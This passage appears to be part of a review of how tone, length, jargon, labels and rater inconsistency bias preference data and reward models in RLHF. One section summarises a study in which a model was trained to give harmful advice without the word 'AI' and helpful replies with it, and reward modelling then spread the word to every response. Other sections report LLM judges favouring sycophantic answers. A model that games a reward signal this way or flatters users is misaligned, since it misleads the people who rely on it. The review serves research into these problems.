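*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied how confident an explanation sounded by changing individual words while keeping the content fixed. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Each of 800 participants read one explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system.

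Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. Confident wording can reduce the number of errors people report even when the content stays the same, though the effect was much smaller than in Hosking's experiment.

These percentages could mean that a confident tone made people less willing to report errors, real or not, rather than worse at finding them. Across the three kinds of flawed explanation, participants reported an error about 58% of the time. This is higher than the figure for any tone, so the tone figures seem to include the sound explanations, where 15.5% of people reported an error that wasn't there. The effect on preference data could be similar whether raters miss an error or choose not to report it, because an unreported error can't lower a response's score.

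The lack of an effect on trust suggests that tone explains only part of the 0.68 correlation and better content explains some of the rest. But trust in a system isn't the same as the quality of a response, and people who already have a view on a moral question may pay less attention to how confident an AI sounds.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a chatbot that paid compliments gave people a stronger sense of social presence than a neutral one did, and this sense was associated with greater trust. The effect of the compliments was small.

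### Whether hedges help people judge accuracy

A model's wording may express less doubt than its internal probabilities do. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this difference in experiments with 301 people, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They used the probability a model assigned to its answer as the measure of its confidence. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

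With the models' normal explanations, participants generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model had assigned the right answer a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now superseded.

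The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with a phrase meaning not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each level of stated certainty. To estimate what accurate hedging would achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In these judgements, participants estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

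Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Raters who compare two responses have an easier task, since they only need to recognise which one is doubtful. Accurate hedges might therefore help them more, but Steyvers and colleagues tested neither comparisons nor a model that consistently hedged in line with its confidence.

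In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI that hedged selectively. When researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and they accepted correct turns about as often as before. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, 69% of its hedges were on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. People accepted errors without a hedge slightly more often. None of the changes with the AI's own hedges was statistically significant, and the samples were small, but they suggest that inaccurate hedging could reduce acceptance of correct responses as much as it reduces acceptance of wrong ones.

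A warning that applies to every response gives people little help in telling reliable responses from unreliable ones. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk lowered people's trust in AI for health information but did not change how confident they were in deciding when to rely on it.

These results create a problem for training. In Hosking's experiment, the cautious responses received the lowest quality ratings. If raters penalise even accurate hedges, a reward model will learn to do the same, and the language model will stop hedging even when it should hedge. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be one reason why models' explanations sound more certain than their probabilities warrant. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve raters, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

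Developers could instead reward hedges that match how often the model is right, but they would need to know how people interpret different phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides a large set of hedging expressions with people's judgements of how confident they sound, and a tool that turns them into confidence scores. The experiments by Hosking, Steyvers and Park identify a source of error in preference data, but none of them trained a model on judgements corrected for tone, so they do not show that removing the error produces a better model.

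### Length and detail

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations separately from the confidence they expressed. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model only stated its answer and how sure it was. The extra text did not help them judge accuracy. With long explanations, their confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when there was no explanation.

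In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that people with little at stake were persuaded by the number of arguments, while those affected by the issue paid more attention to whether the arguments were good. Raters who judge answers to other people's questions usually have little at stake. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until responses became repetitive, which fits Grice's maxim about giving enough information but no more. Length also predicts raters' choices in existing preference datasets, but its effect is harder to separate from that of content in those datasets.

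Longer responses may contain better evidence, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail of AI responses, by changing the number of facts, statistics and sources, and used three levels of confidence. The 304 participants rated their beliefs about factual claims and matters of opinion on a scale from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses moved people along the scale but were less likely to make them change sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misread which side it was on.

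Citing sources can have a similar effect to length. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the claim. But being able to read the sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers.

Explanations don't always increase confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI that explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. It was slightly but reliably higher when the AI's certainty was high. One possible reason this differs from Steyvers's result is that each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare long ones with short ones.

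### Labels that say a text is by an AI

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and vary only what they tell people about its author. *Know Your Author* (2026) does this with two AI-written stories, each labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. One reason the label might affect people's judgments is that they often judge quality by effort and may assume that an AI wrote the story in seconds.

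Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that people trusted the same information more when it was labelled as human-written, and LLM judges showed the same pattern. This could mean that an AI label lowers trust or that a human label raises it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) separates these explanations by including a group without labels. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified their label, the human label raised trust in online comments. Trust averaged 3.69 with a human label, 2.88 with an AI label and 2.71 with no label, and the last two averages did not differ significantly.

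Other experiments have found no penalty for an AI label, or even a benefit. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes a 2024 experiment in which the label did not make messages less persuasive. The Debrief reports on a study in which the label made false claims seem more credible, possibly because people expect machines to be objective. The subject of the text and people's experience with AI may both influence the label's effect.

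People's opinion of an AI label can also differ from their opinion of AI writing. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated relationship advice by an AI above advice by people, even when the labels were swapped. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no loss of trust in AI-altered posts when readers weren't told about the alteration.

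Labels probably have little effect on ordinary preference data, because raters know that both responses come from an AI. An older experiment with Airbnb profiles supports this. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), attributing a profile to an AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Labels are more likely to matter when an evaluation compares a model's responses with those of human experts. Hiding who wrote each response removes the label's effect, although raters may still guess who wrote it.

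### Predicting judgements with formal pragmatics

Grice's maxims don't say how much a hedge should lower a rater's confidence. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model turns his idea into probabilities. It assumes that a speaker chooses words by considering how a listener would interpret them, and that the listener knows this. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) sets out the equations, including a cost for longer wording. Without that cost, the probability that a speaker in state s uses the words u is

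S(u | s) ∝ L(s | u)^α

Here L(s | u) is the probability that a listener would assign to that state if they took the words literally. The parameter α measures how carefully the speaker chooses, and works the same way as β in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose an AI is either sure or unsure that the answer is Paris, and a reader considers both equally likely. If the AI writes "It's Paris", a literal reader concludes that it is sure. "It may be Paris" is compatible with either state, so the literal reader stays at 50%. With α = 1, an AI that is sure chooses between the two phrases in the ratio 1 to 0.5, so it says "may" a third of the time. An AI that is unsure always says "may". A reader who works this out and sees "may" puts the chance that the AI is unsure at 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. With α = 4, the chance is 94%.

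Little work seems to use RSA to predict people's judgements of AI responses. Researchers have fitted it to people's choices in games about identifying objects, as in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024), and have also used it to study language models themselves. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a related model of polite speech to examine how language models balance being informative against being kind. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests whether the judgements 12 language models give as speakers and as listeners fit together as RSA predicts.

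The model predicts that a definite answer will sound more confident to raters when it comes from an AI that sometimes declines to answer, because "It's Paris" is informative only if the AI would have said something else when unsure. In an exploratory analysis, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared AI systems that never refused with ones that refused at varying rates. Participants did not perceive more confidence in the definite answers of the systems that refused. They may have judged each answer separately, or they may not have taken the refusals as a sign of uncertainty. If raters respond the same way, an AI that declines to answer when it doesn't know gains no extra credibility for the answers it gives.

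## Statistical analysis of the language in preference datasets

Preference datasets contain thousands of choices along with the full text of the responses, so computational linguists can study what raters reward without running a new experiment. They measure features of each response, such as its length or its use of lists, and estimate how much each feature raises the chance that raters choose the response. This method covers far more text than an experiment can, but the responses differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference influenced the choice.

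### Regressing choices on features

A program can count words or detect bullet points. For jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, researchers usually have a language model label each response, and they could label assertiveness the same way. They then add the features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(qA − qB + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here qA and qB are the quality of the two responses, and σ is again the S-shaped curve. The term d₁ is the difference in the first feature, such as how many hundreds of words longer A is than B, and w₁ is the number of points that raters add for each unit of that difference. Regression finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

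Suppose response A is 0.2 points worse than response B but 200 words longer, and raters add 0.2 points per 100 words. The extra length adds 0.4 points, which puts A 0.2 points ahead, so raters choose it 55% of the time instead of the 45% they would if they ignored length. A reward model trained on these choices will score the worse response higher unless the training corrects for length.

In 2024 Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two unnamed models, began publishing rankings adjusted for length and formatting. The adjustment uses a regression that estimates one quality score for each model and one weight for each style feature. This removes the advantage a model gets from writing longer responses than its rivals, but it removes too much if the longer responses are also more informative.

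### Why length and information are hard to separate

Suppose every additional 100 words in a dataset contain one more useful fact. One group of raters adds 0.2 points for each fact and doesn't care about length, while another adds 0.2 points for every 100 words and doesn't notice the facts. Both groups make the same choices, so no analysis of those choices can tell them apart. The developer should still treat them differently, because subtracting 0.2 points per 100 words would correct the second group's bias but, with the first group, would train the model to leave out useful facts.

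Adding a count of facts to the regression helps only if some long responses contain few facts and some short ones contain many. The count also has to be accurate. If it misses some of the useful information, the length coefficient will include part of that information's value. More data won't solve either problem.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case of this in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give two kinds of response to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe and kept mentioning "AI", while the other told the user to do harmful things and never mentioned "AI". They then had 20 people each read four responses to each of 50 prompts and pick the best and the worst.

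In 36.05% of the 993 usable prompts, the best response mentioned AI and the worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.31%. A regression on these pairs with the word "AI" as its only feature would estimate that raters add about 3.3 points for the word, enough to win 96% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. But the raters had good reason to choose those responses regardless of the word, so the survey doesn't show that anyone liked the word itself.

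Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's rankings of responses. When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it preferred the version without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. In a separate test, the researchers made responses with and without the word about equally good, and picking the highest-scoring responses no longer made the word more common.

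Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and the word, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. A small share of such pairs may be enough, though. When only 5% of the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset had this pattern, the reward model trained on it still favoured the word.

### Rewriting responses to change one feature

Researchers can separate a feature from the features that usually accompany it by rewriting responses so that only that one changes, as in the experiments on tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used 100 prompts for each feature and compared the choices of reward models, LLM judges and people.

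GPT-4o first rewrote a response to add the feature being studied, for example by making it longer. Rewriting can also change other things, such as how smoothly the text reads, so GPT-4o then rewrote the longer version to make it shorter. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original. Three people judged each pair, and the version chosen by the majority counted as the preferred one.

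Reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Across the five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

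Some of this disagreement probably comes from the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so for these features the raters agreed on individual pairs about as often as they would by chance. Overall, they still tended to reject the longer versions, but a model with the same tendency would contradict many of the majority votes, so the 39.4% overstates the models' errors.

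The human percentages also come from only about 90 pairs per feature, so the 33.7% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The three raters for vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge.

The rewrites didn't always isolate the feature either. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and uses phrases such as "muscular fortification". People who dislike the long version may be reacting to its stilted vocabulary rather than its length.

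### Tracing the models' preferences to their training data

The four reward models in the study were all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from it. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The researchers treat these choices as human, although Skywork also includes pairs that language models wrote and scored.

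A reward model can learn to overvalue jargon from reasonable choices. In the training data, responses with jargon were chosen slightly more than half the time, perhaps because they tended to be more knowledgeable. When GPT-4o added jargon to a response without adding knowledge, people chose the version with jargon only about a fifth of the time, but the reward models chose it nearly half the time.

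The training data explain the preference for length less well. Length had about the same correlation with being chosen in the training data as in people's judgements of the rewritten pairs, which leaned against length. Across all five features, the correlation with being chosen in the rewritten pairs averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data, but they didn't test this by changing the imbalances and retraining the models.

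They tested a correction by taking pairs in which neither response had a given feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The chosen response stayed the same, so the new pair taught the reward model that adding jargon, for example, doesn't make a response better. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with ordinary pairs added, reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

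Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where the models' disagreement with people fell by 23 and 17 points. For length, the models chose the longer version about 15 points less often, but disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. In the new pairs, the response with the feature is always labeled as the worse one, so training teaches the reward model to score lists lower even though people like them. A developer therefore needs to know how people judge a feature before deciding to correct for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the corrected reward models to train a language model, so we don't know whether the correction leads to better responses.

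### Estimating the biases of individual raters

A dataset that records who made each choice allows a different approach. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each rater k a number θk for how many points that rater adds to a response with a particular attribute, such as being much longer than the other one. The probability that rater k chooses A is then

P(A over B) = σ(rA − rB + θk(gA − gB))

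where g is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The method extends DPO, so r comes directly from the language model being trained. Training estimates the raters' biases and changes the language model at the same time. Afterwards the developer discards the biases and keeps the language model.

For example, if a rater adds 0.8 points for length and the model currently rates two responses equally, DPO would give either choice a weight of 0.5 in the next training step. Including the bias lowers the weight to 0.31 if the rater chose the longer response, because the habit partly explains that choice, and raises it to 0.69 if the rater chose the shorter one, because the rater did so despite the habit.

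The votes can show how raters differ. If one rater picks the longer response in 80% of pairs and another picks it in 60% of the same pairs, the quality of the responses can't explain the difference. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes can't reveal the average bias. Suppose length has no real value, but two raters add 1.0 and 0.4 points for it. Each choice would have the same probability if length were really worth 0.4 points and the raters added 0.6 and 0 points beyond that. This is the problem of length and information again, and adding more raters doesn't solve it.

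The developer has to decide some other way how common the attribute should be. By default, the method keeps it about as common as it was in the starting model, but the developer can set a different target. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision. They suggest that the developer could also use judgements from a few raters known to be unbiased, although someone would first have to establish that they were.

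#### Planted biases

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on biases they had created. They ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured names associated with women and with Black people. The starting model used each kind of name about half the time. After DPO, it used a woman's name with probability 0.96 or 0.97, depending on the model, and a name associated with Black people with probability 0.99. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of this shift.

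The estimated biases also correlated with those of the simulated raters, at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. The test favoured the method, because the simulated raters chose by the same formula that the method assumes.

#### Real raters in MultiPref

To study real choices, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 identified raters judged 10,461 pairs of responses. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and removing ties left 30,847 judgements. When one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one about 73% of the time. They chose responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over unformatted ones just as often.

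| Training method | Average length, 0.5-billion-parameter model | Average length, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 tokens | 310 tokens |
| DPO | 385 tokens | 378 tokens |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 341 tokens | 344 tokens |
| BA-DPO, a bias for each rater | 335 tokens | 347 tokens |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added. Estimating a separate bias for each rater made little difference, because the language model is trained without rater identities and can only fit what the raters have in common. The individual estimates are more useful for checking the raters.

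It isn't clear that removing half is right, because longer answers are sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also checked how well each trained model's implicit scores predicted new choices by the raters. After DPO, the smaller model was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, a sign that it was using length to predict the choices. With BA-DPO, the difference fell to 2 points or less, which shows that the model relied less on length. That is an improvement only if the raters' shared preference for length was a bias.

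An older method that applies a fixed penalty for length removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but it overcorrected by the same test, because the model now tended to favour the shorter response. At the penalty's published strength, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more Markdown than after DPO. Correcting for one feature can therefore push a model towards another that raters also reward.

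BA-DPO has a similar weakness, since it corrects only for attributes that the developer names. In Hahm's experiment, a developer would not have thought to name the word "AI" without first noticing the pattern. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) offers a way to find candidate attributes. It derives readable principles from preference data, tests them with AI annotators, and lets people inspect the results for bias. These principles still describe correlations, so researchers would need rewritten pairs to find out which ones affect raters' choices.

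#### Two different answers about length

Raters in MultiPref chose the much longer response 73% of the time, while those in Bharadwaj's study chose the lengthened one 34% of the time. This is most likely because longer responses in MultiPref often contained more useful material, whereas GPT-4o was instructed to lengthen the responses in Bharadwaj's study without changing anything else. If so, much of the apparent length bias in ordinary preference data is a preference for information.

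However, the two studies used different prompts and raters, and Bharadwaj's raters had to write a reason for each choice, which may have made them less inclined to reward padding. Settling the question would require the same raters to judge both natural pairs and lengthened versions of the same responses, with and without giving reasons.

Comparing rewritten pairs also doesn't show whether a preference is a mistake. People who choose the structured version of the same content may find it easier to use, or they may overestimate how thorough it is. To tell which, researchers need another measure, such as how well people understand or remember the content.

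### LLM judges as stand-ins for raters

Many of the studies described so far used LLM judges in place of people. These judges agree with people reasonably well when one response is clearly better. In Hahm's survey, GPT-4.1 and the person chose the same response as the best of four 54% of the time (25% by chance). GPT-4.1 ranked the person's best response above their worst 75% of the time (50% by chance). Many of the responses in that survey were deliberately harmful, so agreement on ordinary responses could be lower.

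An LLM judge that agrees with people on most pairs can still have different biases from theirs. In Bharadwaj's rewritten pairs, three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often as people did. A developer who replaced human raters with these judges could therefore make a model more sycophantic than its users want. The judges also differed markedly from people on length and vagueness. Newer models have replaced all three judges and may have different biases.

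Models and people can respond differently to the order of questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tasks that people had done in a 2019 study. In one, a man and a woman have each done something typical of a profession, such as putting out a fire. An unnamed person then says that the man is more likely to belong to that profession, and the participant rates this statement. The models' ratings changed with the order in which the man and the woman appeared, while people's did not.

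The models and people also estimated the chance that someone was a pilot or a flight attendant, before and after learning that the person had spoken to air traffic control. The models gave different estimates when they were first asked how often each profession speaks to air traffic control, but people did not. In a similar task about doctors and nurses, the order of the questions affected people too, though less than it affected the models.

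Some of these effects look large mainly because the models' answers vary so little. In the task about doctors, all 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when the questions came in one order, and the median was 95% when they came in the other. Claude's ratings also varied less than people's for a statement that a male surgeon was more likely to be a doctor than a female one. Claude gave the statement the lowest possible score for fairness every time, while people's median ratings of the statement's qualities were 3 to 4 out of 7. Asking one model 840 times doesn't produce the range of opinion that 840 people would.

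Vitali and Banaji's results show that a bias found in an LLM judge may be absent or much weaker in people. An experiment that uses only LLM judges therefore can't establish what influences human raters, even if the judges' average ratings look plausible. The results don't show how much order matters in preference data, because Vitali and Banaji did not ask anyone to judge AI responses.

Using a model as the judge can also make it hard to tell whether a correction worked. Ferrara and colleagues scored their trained models' responses with a separate reward model. Among the versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, average scores rose with response length, from 4.9 for the starting model to 6.7 for the method with the longest responses. BA-DPO scored 6.1 and DPO 6.5. BA-DPO's lower score could mean that its responses were worse, or only that they were shorter. The researchers did not have people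 compare the responses.

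## Studies that ask raters the same question twice or in other words

Preference datasets usually contain each rater's judgement of a pair only once, so they can't show whether the rater would make the same choice again. Survey researchers check this by repeating the question. Someone who holds an opinion should give about the same answer a week later, or when the question is reworded or the options are reordered. If the answer keeps changing, the question may not be measuring an opinion.

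### Why people's answers change

The political scientist Philip Converse published the classic evidence in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and gave more or less random answers, known as non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do have opinions.

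In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one likely to win a small sum and one with a smaller chance of a larger sum. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, which nobody with a fixed ranking of the two would do. In 1995 Slovic argued that people often have no ranking to report, so they construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. A rater may think about accuracy when asked which response is "better" and about tone when asked which one they "like", so they can sincerely give different answers.

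Jon Krosnick added effort as a cause in 1991. Answering a question properly takes work, and many people do just enough to give an acceptable answer, which he called satisficing. He expected more satisficing when a question is hard and when people are less able to answer it or have little reason to care. All three conditions may apply to a rater comparing two long answers to a stranger's legal question.

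A rater can answer a question consistently even when it doesn't measure what it was meant to. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups of people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word "helpful" as an example. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Given the two responses about flat bread, the first rater might always pick the one that names the cause, and the second the one that praises the baker. Repeating the question would not reveal that they understand "helpful" differently.

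Researchers can check whether groups understand a word differently by comparing their answers to several questions. If two groups give the same responses equal scores for accuracy and warmth but different scores for helpfulness, they may be using "helpfulness" differently. Interviews can then show what raters took the word to mean. If the groups understood it differently, researchers can make the question clearer, but a real difference in values might justify training the model to treat the groups differently.

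### How often raters repeat their choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people said which of two AI responses they would rather receive, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, close to Converse's 13 in 20. When people had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". These percentages imply groups of only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still considered the weaker preferences too unreliable for testing their models and used only the stronger ones.

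A figure of 68% has more than one possible explanation. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Raters who gave the same answer twice for 68% of the pairs may have had a mild preference about every pair and followed it four times in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68. But they may instead have had a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and chosen at random for the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. Asking a third time would not help distinguish these explanations, because both predict three identical answers for 52% of the pairs. They predict four identical answers for 41% and 44% of the pairs respectively, and a researcher would need a very large sample to detect that difference.

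Random choices by raters do limited damage to a reward model, less than biases that raters share, such as a preference for longer responses. If raters choose at random between two responses, each wins about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula correctly gives the two responses similar scores.

Some judgements are much more repeatable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. Different people agreed much less, especially about similarity of meaning, where the agreement score was 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Raters can therefore be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with others, though similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality.

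#### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters recognised their own choices, rather than asking them the same question again. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected in only 9% of the 200 cases. One person rejected a response that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" when told they had chosen it. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces.

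The result is only weak evidence for Wu's view that raters construct their preferences. The page didn't show the two responses together, so raters may have forgotten which was which, and some may have noticed the switch without objecting. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of it. The switch also came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have chosen differently if asked again.

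Wu then reversed a random share of the choices in an existing preference dataset and trained reward models on it. In a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the choices lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank faster. Reversing about 16% of the choices halved the gap, compared with about 33% in a model with 2 billion parameters. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this shrinkage, which gives the penalty in RLHF more influence on training.

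### Different ratings for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find non-attitudes and constructed preferences in existing data. They argue that developers should establish whether raters' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They used two datasets in which the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, an international collection of conversations, users scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts rather than responses, scoring how harmful each was from 0 to 100.

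To find similar prompts, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which they describe as about one standard deviation of a rater's score changes.

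| Dataset | Similar pairs | Ratings at least 15 points apart | Inconsistent share for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Not all of these differences are contradictions. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. People rated that prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points in about 106 cases. The researchers' later analysis treats these answers as consistent, but the 35.7% includes them. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

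PRISM's 19.9% figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same response. In the rest, the responses may have deserved different scores. The paper's appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. That pool probably contains many different responses to the same prompt. Neither 19.9% nor 54.9% is therefore a good estimate of how often people change their minds about the same response.

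#### The 44 exact repeats

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The two scores were 15 to 90 points apart, and 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted it by its likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person had scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and the researchers could think of no preference that would explain this.
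- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
- Four looked like mistakes in doing the task. One response merely repeated the user's prompt and still received 47 on one occasion, after or before a score of 1.
- In the last case, the AI agreed with a political statement and received 63 and 85. The researchers took this as a real attitude that the person had not yet settled.

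Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. They acknowledge that the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

They also sorted the cases themselves, partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They report that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, but this follows largely from that criterion. The scores alone don't separate the categories, because someone who isn't reading might give a greeting 10 and then 100, or a repeated prompt 1 and then 47.

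The way PRISM collected ratings may also explain some cases. Several of the repeated prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as thanking the AI for its advice, which people seldom type twice. After the first turn, PRISM generally showed users two responses from the same model, so some of the repeats could be identical responses on one screen, scored by someone who assumed that one had to score higher than the other.

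#### The reworded prompts

In the most extreme case in PluriHarms, one person gave two requests harm ratings of 100 and 0. Both requests asked for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference in ratings to the wording, since the requests are so alike.

Other people also rated the first request as more harmful (79.6 versus 64.7 on average). The second request is phrased in terms of maximising power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering. On another equivalent pair, about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), although 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points. Averaging over many raters largely cancels individual changes in opposite directions but not shared reactions, so the reactor pair is more worrying for training. A single researcher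 decided which pairs were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how common shared reactions are.

#### Whether inconsistent raters see less harm

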